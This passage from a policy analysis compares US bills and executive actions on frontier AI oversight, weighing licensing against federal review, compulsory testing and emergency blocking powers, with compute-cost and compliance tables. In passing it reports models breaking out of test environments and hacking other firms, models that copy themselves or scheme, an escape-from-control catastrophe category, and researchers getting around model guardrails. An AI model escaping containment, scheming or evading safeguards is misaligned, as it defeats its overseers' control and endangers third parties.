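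The definition of deployment limits the bill further. Deploying a model means releasing it, selling it or giving access to it outside the developer's custody, including by publishing its weights. A company could use a covered model internally indefinitely, even to build its next model, without triggering a review.

### Testing first and licensing later

Hawley and Blumenthal proposed licensing in 2023, but in 2025 they called for testing first. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) proposes a federal testing programme whose stated purpose is to give Congress the evidence it needs to decide on permanent oversight.

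S. 2938 drops facial recognition and covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the summary in LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Developers of these systems must take part in the programme and hand over any requested material, which can include code, training data, model weights and architecture details. Nobody may deploy a covered system without complying. The fine is at least $1 million for each day of violation, or $365 million for a full year. A year of fines at that rate is about what some frontier models cost to train, so it would hurt, but a very rich company that was sure of its product could pay it.

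The Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, would do the testing. Some tests would be secret, and others would attack the model at least as hard as real users do when they try to get around its safeguards.

LegisLetter describes a duty to participate in the programme but no score that a model must reach. A developer that stays out can't lawfully release its model, but the programme isn't a licence, because a developer that hands over everything could release its model even if it did terribly on every test. The department has no approval to give, so the developer wouldn't have to wait for one. The department could perhaps slow a release by asking for more and more material, since the developer has to provide whatever the programme requests.

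Licensing reappears in the plan that the department would have to send Congress within 360 days. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an analysis by a research institute that considers superintelligence a threat to civilisation, treats licensing as an option for the plan, along with certification, monitoring and a new agency. Under the bill as introduced in the U.S. Senate, however, the plan "shall" recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, all informed by the test data. It must also report test results on models that can copy themselves, scheme or automate AI development.

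The department would also have to evaluate whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and recommend what to do about it. MIRI notes with approval that even nationalisation is among the options. So S. 2938 would place only mild requirements on the next release but leave later regulation very open-ended. The department would also have little time to learn, because it would have to recommend a permanent system within 360 days and would spend part of that time setting up the programme that produces the evidence.

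### The MONITOR Act

The MONITOR Act, from Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, was the first bill since the 2023 framework to require an official's approval. In September 2026 Schiff praised the idea of putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and argued that the law should require them of every company (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). He introduced the act on 3 December as part of a wider package. The news release, carried by Targeted News Service, said the act would provide oversight of "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development".

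The fullest comparison of MONITOR with its rivals, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), appeared the next day in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter that favours strong regulation. The article describes MONITOR as a full licensing regime, under which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would be in charge, but it would rely on private auditors, called independent verification organisations, to do the testing. The bill would leave stronger state laws in place.

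That settles which act needs approval and who is in charge. Hashim and colleagues do not report MONITOR's threshold, its standard, its deadline or what happens if the regulator does not respond. These details matter a great deal for judging the objections, and the last matters most.

Two bills that both forbid release without approval could treat the same developer in opposite ways, depending on what happens when the regulator is late. Suppose a developer finishes a model in March, a verification organisation reports in April that it found nothing alarming, and a backlogged regulator hasn't replied by July. If MONITOR only forbids release without approval, releasing the model would still be illegal. If it also provides for automatic approval when the regulator misses its deadline, the developer could have released the model weeks earlier, much as a drug company can start a trial when the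 FDA doesn't object in time.

Using private testers also creates two possible queues, one at the verification organisation and one at the regulator. RAIA has the same structure, and it too leaves open who chooses and pays the private firm. A regulator short of technical staff would probably rely heavily on the private report, which would speed up decisions but give the verification organisation much of the real power over a release.

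Hashim and colleagues remark that MONITOR would "in effect" formalise the Trump administration's current approach. This describes the administration's practice better than the executive order of June 2026, which expressly avoids creating a licence. If the leading developers already show their models to officials before release and act on the feedback, a law requiring approval would change their routine less than it would change their legal position, since MONITOR would remove their option to refuse. Federal pressure has also grown. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

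### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy of Utah, a Republican, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act on 19 November 2026. Beyer announced the full discussion draft on 2 December. Sponsors release a discussion draft for comment before introducing a bill, so the clauses may well change.

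*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and due process for companies. In it, Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other firms. Maloy stressed clear rules, an outside check on the companies' work, and room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

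Hashim and colleagues report that the December draft would require models to meet safety standards set by the government. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before deployment, including models meant only for internal use. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties.

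This is odd given Schiff's September essay, which praised the idea of monitors inside the companies. Of the two bills, only SAFE puts government testers there.

Covering internal use makes a big difference because the incidents Jacobs complained of began in test environments, before anyone had released the models involved. A law that applies only at release would come too late for such incidents. SAFE, unlike S. 5616, would also reach a laboratory that kept its best model private and used it to do AI research.

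SAFE would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models, limit the speed of development. CAISI could require a company to "specify ... and adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or instead in the inputs, which would presumably include computing power. It could also require set levels of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people. Permits to release finished products do not give officials that kind of control.

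Under the draft bill, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, the standards would arrive around the end of 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem.

In the outline's announcement, Jacobs described a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That is a stricter test than "unacceptably dangerous", the phrase in Transformer's account of the power to block a release. The draft most likely contains both powers, an emergency one for the first 18 months and beyond, and an ordinary one to accompany the new standards. If there is only one power, how often a Secretary can use it will depend on which wording the bill adopts.

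### Why MONITOR is a licence and SAFE is closer to a blocking power

If a developer's model is ready and the government does nothing, the developer can't release it under MONITOR because it has no approval (unless the bill treats silence as consent). Under SAFE, the developer can go ahead if the model meets the standards and the evaluators have tested it, because the Commerce Secretary has issued no order.

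When officials are overworked or indecisive, a licensing requirement therefore keeps safe models off the market, while a blocking power lets dangerous ones through. Under licensing, the applicant must also persuade the regulator that the model is acceptable. Under a blocking law, a Secretary who wants to stop a release must reach a conclusion about that particular model and, given the due process the sponsors promise, will probably have to defend it.

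SAFE is closer to a blocking power than to a license, but it isn't a pure example of a blocking power, for two reasons. Its standards are binding, so a developer breaks the law by releasing a model that falls short of them, even if the Secretary never notices. The government also tests models before deployment. Hashim and colleagues don't report whether a developer has to wait if the evaluators are late. If so, a shortage of evaluators would delay releases just as a shortage of licensing officials would.

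A licensing bill such as MONITOR can be less strict than other bills. Hashim and colleagues rank SAFE as the strongest of the current bills, ahead of MONITOR, because of its government testers, its liability rules and its power over the pace of research. Even an executive who fears licensing above all might find MONITOR easier to live with than SAFE.

### The Senate talks and the industry's own draft

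In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill on the most advanced AI models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report. As reported, the bill would give developers of these models a duty of care, let the government block releases it judged unsafe, allow companies to challenge a block in federal court, and override state AI laws. The senators had published no text, and in October Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, thought a deal looked a long way off.

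Advocacy groups tried to influence those talks. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and others sent a letter to the Senate's leaders. They asked for binding standards set by the government rather than the companies, compulsory independent audits, and for states to keep the right to go further. They didn't ask for a licence. SAFE closely matches their requests on standards and state powers, and its government evaluators partly meet the request for audits. A third current bill, the FRONTIER Act, has no binding federal safety standards, so it doesn't meet the groups' main demand.

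The closest industry has come to a counter-proposal is a bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in October, which Politico obtained and published. According to a company spokesperson quoted in New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), it would require frontier developers to test the most powerful models, be open about the findings, undergo independent evaluation and have a strong security programme. The spokesperson's list does not include approval before release or the power to block that Dario Amodei had asked for in June.

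Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. Hashim wants tougher laws than most of the industry does, but the spokesperson's own list supports at least part of the criticism.

The draft may already be a poor guide to what Anthropic would accept. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei suggested a power over training that is closer to SAFE.

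Little time remains to pass any of the current texts. MONITOR and S. 2938 will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help Schiff, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. SAFE is the only one of the three newest proposals with a Republican sponsor.

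The table gives the five answers for each text. "Not reported" means that Hashim and colleagues' comparison leaves the point open.

| | Models and developers covered | Act that needs approval | Who decides | Standard and deadline | If the authority is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (2023) | Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, and of models for high-risk uses | Developing such models, under a company licence | Independent oversight body | Programmes for risk, testing, data and incidents; no deadline | Not addressed |
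| S. 5616 (2024) | Models over 10^26 operations that are general-purpose or built for listed dangerous fields, with US users | None, but the developer must run an evaluation and the office can prohibit deployment | Review office in the Commerce Department, with appeal to the Secretary | Insufficiently mitigated chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risk; 90 days | No prohibition; effect of a late review unclear |
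| S. 2938 (2025) | Systems over 10^26 operations | None, but deployment is unlawful without taking part in testing | Department of Energy runs the tests | Participation, with no pass mark; plan to Congress within 360 days | No approval to wait for |
| MONITOR Act (2026) | Advanced models; threshold not reported | Release | New Commerce Department regulator, relying on private verification organisations | Not reported | No release, unless the bill treats silence as consent |
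| SAFE AI Act draft (2026) | Frontier models; threshold not reported | None, but models must meet federal standards and undergo tests before internal or external deployment | Government evaluators test; the Commerce Secretary can block | Federal safety standards, and a block if the model seems unacceptably dangerous; most measures start after 18 months | Release can go ahead if the model meets the standards; effect of late testing not reported |

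## What a licence should be compared with

Since June 2026, federal officials have examined some of the strongest models before their public release, and companies, campaigners and members of Congress have proposed ways to formalise that review. Rejecting a licence would therefore not leave frontier developers in the United States free of oversight. An objection to licensing counts only if it does not also apply to the realistic alternative. For example, if officials already hold releases back without a published standard, the discretion a licence would give them is a poor reason to prefer the present arrangement.

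The realistic alternatives to a licence are federal review as the administration practises it, compulsory testing by a body that can't stop a release, and outside auditing backed by an emergency stop.

### What the June order provides

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Fortune (2026) reported that he had cancelled a May signing that executives were due to attend because he disliked the draft and didn't want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), earlier drafts gave the government 90 days of early access to a model, and the signed order gives it 30.

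The order is mainly about hacking. It directs officials to build a classified benchmark of how good models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are good enough to count as "covered frontier models". A model with alarming biological abilities but ordinary hacking skills wouldn't be covered. A developer can ask whether its model counts. If it does, the 30 days of government access apply, and the developer can help to choose the trusted partners who get the model next. The White House's stated aim is to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. In practice that means letting banks and utilities find holes in their software before criminals have the same tool.

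The order places the 30 days before the release to trusted partners and sets no waiting period for public release, although JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* described the 30 days as a period before public release. The clause that rules out compulsory licensing limits only what its own section authorises. A later clause preserves every power that agencies hold under other laws. Another provides that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a company that thought officials had treated it unfairly would need some other law to sue under.

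The administration presents all this as cooperation. In a post that Fortune quoted, the White House described a process for labs to "voluntarily share cutting-edge cyber models". According to JURIST, officials contrast Trump's work "hand-in-hand with American industry" with what they see as a top-down approach under Joe Biden. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* recalled that some officials had earlier talked about an "FDA for AI", but the May draft and the final order both ruled that out. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) was more guarded, calling the order "voluntary in form" but drawing attention to the classified benchmarks and the government-managed review window.

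### Two releases that officials held back

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to both, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical essay from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the department sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licences after researchers found ways around the models' safety guardrails, and that the United States had never before applied export controls directly to model weights. Export rules can treat giving a foreigner in the United States access as an export, which may be why Americans lost access too. The Center for American Progress gives no end date for the controls.

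OpenAI next showed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June instead of launching it publicly, saying the government had asked it to. Altman called it "bad news". On 8 July, 12 days after the preview, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

The June order doesn't explain those 12 days. It gives the government access first and trusted partners access next, and it doesn't restrict public release after that. The public had to wait for GPT-5.6 after the partners got it because officials asked for more than their own framework required, and OpenAI agreed. By September Altman was calling the review of a later model, Astra, productive, so either the process had improved or OpenAI thought it prudent not to criticise it.

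Officials keep most of what they test for secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework meant to set out the testing process met its 1 August deadline, but that the White House wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The White House invited companies to read the framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026), but didn't show it to the public. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

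### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September the White House announced a second executive order and an accord with industry. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

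The SI Force is to put the accord into practice with six frontier developers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have such a body, and a brokerage generally can't deal with the public unless it belongs. If an AI body worked the same way, the industry would be running its own licensing scheme.

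The SI Force's most concrete demand so far is that frontier developers hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. No federal law requires such audits, so a company that missed the deadline would risk the administration's displeasure more than a fine. That risk isn't small, given what happened in June.

### Is federal review already a licence?

Adam Conner argues in his Center for American Progress essay that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though he concedes that no single step creates one. The administration sets the standards, influences who gets early access to a model and decides when the public can have it, and the controls on Anthropic show all other developers what might happen if they refuse.

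Legally, though, GPT-5.6 didn't need a licence. OpenAI could have launched it on 26 June without breaking any licensing law, and if officials had never replied, it could have launched whenever it was willing to take the risk. Mythos and Fable did need a licence, at least for anything that counts as an export. But the Commerce Department imposed those controls on two named models from one company, after people had already started using them, and the controls put no duty on anyone else.

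"De facto licensing" therefore describes the incentives fairly well, but not the law. A developer that saw what happened to Anthropic will probably wait for the administration's approval, but it could refuse to. A company that expected the administration to back down could release its model and argue afterwards, which would be an offence under a licensing statute. Two episodes in one month are also weak evidence of a whole system, and Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

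Conner calls the export controls a "stark contradiction" to the June order. They do clash with its tone, but they don't contradict its text, because the clause against licensing covers only the voluntary framework and the order doesn't change other legal powers.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* makes a stronger claim, that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". "Regularly preventing" goes further than the known cases, in which officials forced two models off the market and got a third to launch in stages. "Unpublished" would be more accurate than "unspecified", because the NSA may have exact criteria and the order lets officials share their assessments with developers where appropriate. However, the reported reason for acting against Anthropic was weak guardrails, which the classified benchmark of hacking ability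 doesn't measure. So the benchmark can't be the whole standard, and developers have no public document listing the rest of it.

Both groups want the government to have a role in releases. Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. ARI wants binding federal standards. Both dislike a gate on releases that has no basis in statute, which a licensing law would at least provide. RAAIA would have given officials a lot of discretion, but a rejected applicant could have gone to an appeals board and a court, neither of which the June order guarantees.

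### Testing without a veto

OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation, published in June 2026, would make CAISI testing compulsory for covered models but leave the release decision to the developer. CAISI couldn't block a release, and if it missed its testing deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

This deals with delay about as thoroughly as a testing rule can, because a slow agency can't lengthen the wait. It also makes a pass mark less important. CAISI's staff would still have to measure what a model can do, which is hard, but they wouldn't have to decide how much danger is too much.

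The weakness shows when a test goes badly. Suppose CAISI finds that a model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, and the developer thinks the test was unrealistic. The developer can still release the model, restrained only by embarrassment, the risk of lawsuits from anyone the model later harms, and whatever other powers the government has.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Unless Congress also limited those controls, an alarming test result could lead the department to block a model within days, probably with less notice and less of a hearing than a law written for blocking models would provide. A developer that supports testing because it comes without a veto should check what other powers the department has.

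Anthropic and Google also published blueprints, but Anthropic's doesn't belong in this group because Amodei's June plan includes a power to block releases. Google's includes certification and annual audits but no such power. An annual audit doesn't delay any particular release, but it may find a bad one many months late.

OpenAI's position may have moved closer to a licence since June. Its founders proposed proof of safeguards in November, and how close that comes to a licence depends on who would judge the proof. The June blueprint is still the clearest example of testing without a veto, and someone who objects to licences but accepts some regulation probably has something like it in mind.

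### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The main alternative in Congress began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated in early June. It ran to 269 pages, according to the blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The draft would have required large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risk, report safety incidents and submit to third-party audits, according to *Frequently Asked Questions, Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) from Trahan's office.

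Seven weeks later the two members introduced the draft's provisions on frontier oversight as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the bill was sent to two House committees on 23 July. In the announcement carried by Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" but said it had flaws.

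The sponsors narrowed the part of the bill that overrides state law. Roll Call (2026) reported that the June draft would have displaced state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, but only for three years. The July text overrides state law only on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, and only where they concern catastrophic risk. California's law on publishing summaries of training data, which the June draft would have displaced, would probably survive. The July text has no three-year limit, though, so its override would not expire. It also seems to bar states from requiring their approval before a model is released, if the reason is catastrophic risk. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, it would be ruling out that kind of state licensing as well as declining to license models itself.

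Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full bill text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted new language on keeping models contained. The updated act is still not a licensing bill, and it still lacks the kind of binding federal safety standards that SAFE would set. The clauses described below are from the July bill.

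### What the FRONTIER Act asks of each developer

U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies by size, and the duties accumulate from one tier to the next.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model no later than its release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
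| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly compliance audit; report regularly on risks from internal use; register |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period | Retain a licensed independent verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

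A company must pass both financial tests to move up a tier. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on a secret model and sold nothing would therefore be in the bottom tier, with no auditor, even though it might worry people more than a company with a popular chatbot.

Registration is a little like a licence, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement needs no official approval and covers little more than the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for not having one is $10,000 a day, a trivial sum for these companies.

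The main supervision applies to the very large developers. Each hires its own verification organisation as an auditor, which gets access to staff, systems and unredacted records and judges whether the company's precautions are good enough. The auditor sends its report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate the wording first. The developer has 14 days to tell the auditor how it will respond to any recommendations, and the auditor has another seven to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate.

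An auditor that a company picks and pays has a reason to be lenient. The bill's main answer is to require the government to revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor has verified turn out to lack adequate precautions, unless the auditor had spotted the problem, recommended a sufficient remedy and been ignored. That is a strong threat if officials are prepared to carry it out, but they may hesitate if there are only two or three auditors. ARI, which thinks there is no healthy market for such auditors yet, would start with government examiners. Later, each developer would choose one accredited auditor and the government would assign another.

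Auditing would also be slow to start. Regulations on licensing auditors are due 180 days after enactment, and no developer needs an auditor until a year after the first suitable one is licensed. The SI Force's December deadline is much sooner. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would be in charge. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises the July text for creating that official's office in a single line of its definitions.

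### The risk standard and its missing duty

Auditors would assess whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophe means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a kind the bill lists, such as help with a weapon or a model escaping control.

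This test is easier to pass than it sounds. Suppose a model will bring $10 billion in benefits and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster that kills 1,000 people. If an auditor counts each death as a loss of $10 million, the expected harm is 0.001 × 1,000 × $10 million, or $10 million. The benefits are a thousand times larger, so the model passes, even if the developer skipped a cheap precaution that would have halved the risk. The definition doesn't specify a method, and a cautious auditor could reject this calculation, but a commercially successful model still starts with a huge advantage.

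A developer that fails the test may not have to do anything, either. The auditing section has penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire an auditor, denying it access or failing to answer its report, but none for rejecting its recommendations. The drafters evidently expected some developers to reject good advice, since they protect the licence of an auditor whose good advice was ignored. So a very large developer could receive a damning report, reply on time that it disagreed, and release the model, after which only the emergency power could stop it.

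### How the emergency stop works

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", whatever the developer's size. An auditor that finds such a risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The bill defines the phrase as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. Under a literal reading, a model that poses a material risk today qualifies even if no disaster is close. A court might insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but a Secretary who wanted to act early could cite the bill's definition.

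An order would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary picks, holds it, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The government has to show adequate evidence for the order.
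3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order that sets out the facts and reasons in writing.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

One provisional order and one final order could keep a model off the market for 135 days. For the first 45 days, the developer could challenge the order in court only by arguing that the law was unconstitutional. After that, it could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

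ARI's proposal puts the burden of going to court on the government. An emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a judge to extend it, and the judge would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A developer facing a mistaken order would much prefer ARI's version. Unlike a licence, both proposals leave ordinary releases alone. Under RAAIA, every high-concern model would have waited for an answer, with a target of 60 days. Most models wouldn't wait at all under the FRONTIER Act, but some could wait more than four months.

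The July bill would also make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This clause looks like a response to what happened to Anthropic, and a developer could ask a court to throw out an action that bypassed the procedure. But the clause might not apply if the Commerce Department justified export controls by a different national-security concern, such as a foreign government obtaining the weights. The bill would therefore only partly address Conner's worry about unwritten power.

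### Who can stop a release

The last row of the table shows RAAIA as an example of a full licence. "Not reported" means that the published accounts of a plan do not specify that point.

| Arrangement | Who can stop a release | On what ground | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal review since June 2026 | Commerce Department, through export controls; other officials can only ask | Unpublished; reportedly weak guardrails in Anthropic's case | None under the June order; other law may offer one |
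| OpenAI blueprint (June 2026) | Nobody; CAISI only tests | None | None needed |
| Google blueprint (2026) | No official with discretion to block; effect of failing certification not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Anthropic plan (June 2026) | Federal government | Unacceptable risk in one of four named areas | Not reported |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Hearing in the Commerce Department, then a federal court once the order is final |
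| ARI blueprint | Senior officials in named offices | Present or imminent severe harm | Order lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it |
| RAAIA (2024) | Licensing agency, by refusing a permit | Application scores too low | Appeals board, then the courts |

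## Does licensing burden start-ups and ordinary software?

Most software companies never train a large AI model. They rent access to someone else's model, adapt one, or don't use AI at all. David Sacks's complaint that compliance costs hurt small firms most therefore depends on whether a bill's thresholds cover these companies, which can largely be calculated.

### What a training run costs

The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text that it processes during training. The 6 comes from counting operations. For each token, the computer uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and then only that part counts.)

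RAAIA's lower threshold is 10^24 FLOP, about what it takes to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens (6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.4 × 10^12)). Meta's largest Llama 2 model, released in 2023, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so it would have fallen just under the threshold. A Llama 3 model of the same size, released a year later, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and would have been at about six times the threshold.

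If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours and costs about $1.4 million. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. A run of 10^27 FLOP, roughly the size of those used to train today's leading models, costs about $1.4 billion.

These assumptions still look reasonable in late 2026, to within a factor of two. The assumed speed is about 40% of the peak for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. The newer B200 has slightly more than twice the peak speed. At the same efficiency, the smallest run would cost about $1.2 million if a B200 rented for $4 an hour, and about $1.9 million at $6. The $2 rate for the H100 is the less certain assumption, because a small customer that needs chips at short notice will probably pay more. None of these figures includes salaries, data or failed experiments, which can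 easily cost more than the final run.

Drafters seem to have assumed similar costs. The New York State Assembly's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, a version of the state's frontier safety bill, paired a threshold of 10^26 operations with a compute cost above $100 million.

### Three developers under five bills

Suppose a start-up, a mid-sized lab and a giant each train a general-purpose model, at a cost of $1.4 million, $140 million and $1.4 billion. The start-up's training run uses just over 10^24 FLOP, and the mid-sized lab's uses just over 10^26. The table shows what each company would owe and includes the FRONTIER Act for comparison.

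| | Start-up ($1.4 million) | Mid-sized lab ($140 million) | Giant ($1.4 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAAIA | Registration and monthly tests; permits only if the model reaches the high-concern tier | Probably permits | Permits |
| RAIA | Nothing | Nothing, if the $1 billion exemption refers to a single run | Independent audit and a deployment permit |
| S. 5616 | Nothing | Evaluation and notice; no permit, but officials can prohibit deployment | Same as the mid-sized lab |
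| S. 2938 | Nothing | Federal testing; no permit | Same as the mid-sized lab |
| FRONTIER Act | Nothing | Reports on models and incidents; no permit | Also a safety framework, a yearly audit and registration, if revenue is above $50 million |

Only RAAIA applies to the start-up. Sacks is right that compliance costs are mostly fixed. If registration and testing took $200,000 of staff time, that would equal a seventh of the start-up's compute spending, but only one seven-hundredth of the mid-sized lab's.

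The bigger risk to the start-up is the rule that puts a model in the permit tier when it scores 80% on a listed benchmark. Training methods improve, so $1.4 million buys a better model every year, and cheap models eventually pass benchmarks that only the best models passed in 2024. If the agency left an old benchmark on its list, a start-up could reach 80% with a model that no expert considered dangerous. The start-up would then have to stop training and apply for permits. The agency could prevent this by replacing its benchmarks often.

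The mid-sized lab's position under RAAIA is less certain. Its model uses a tenth of the compute of today's leading models, so officials might not consider it near the frontier. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that, by outside estimates, only a few models exceeded 10^26 FLOP, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. A model of that size can probably do at least one thing that would have worried officials a year ago, and one such capability is enough to require permits.

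Under RAIA, the same lab would have no obligations for this run. If the exemption refers to total spending on training, the lab would lose it with its eighth run of this size. RAIA therefore covers fewer developers than the FRONTIER Act, even though only RAIA requires licenses. A lab like this one might have less paperwork under RAIA.

Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that it focuses only on the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models and not on start-ups, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). That is accurate for audits, which apply only to companies spending at least $1 billion, but less accurate for reports. The June draft covered a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million, as the Future of Privacy Forum's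 *Frontier AI Goes Federal* pointed out. The July text has no such minimum in the lowest tier, so a well-funded lab with no customers would now have to report. However, a company that can spend $140 million on one training run can afford to report on it.

The table omits MONITOR and SAFE because the published comparison of the two doesn't give their thresholds. If MONITOR had no size threshold, the objection would fully apply to it, though accounts of the bill describe it as covering only advanced models.

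### Companies that adapt or rent a model

Sacks's argument about small firms with many custom models is strongest against rules on fine-tuning. Suppose a company adapts a 700-billion-parameter model to legal work, using 100 million tokens of contracts and court filings. By the same formula, the fine-tuning takes 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about $580 of chip time. If the original is a high-concern model and the change is substantial, RAAIA requires a new permit. A company that built a separate version for each of 20 law firms might need 20 permits, even though fine-tuning all 20 would use only about $12,000 of computing.

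The bill's definitions may spare the legal company from needing permits, probably by accident. RAAIA applies its 10^24 FLOP threshold to a system's "final training run". If those words mean the last round of training, nearly all fine-tuned models are low-concern, including a frontier model adapted to design toxins. If they mean all the training behind the finished model, the legal company needs its permits. An agency would surely choose the second reading, but a company accused of a crime would argue for the first.

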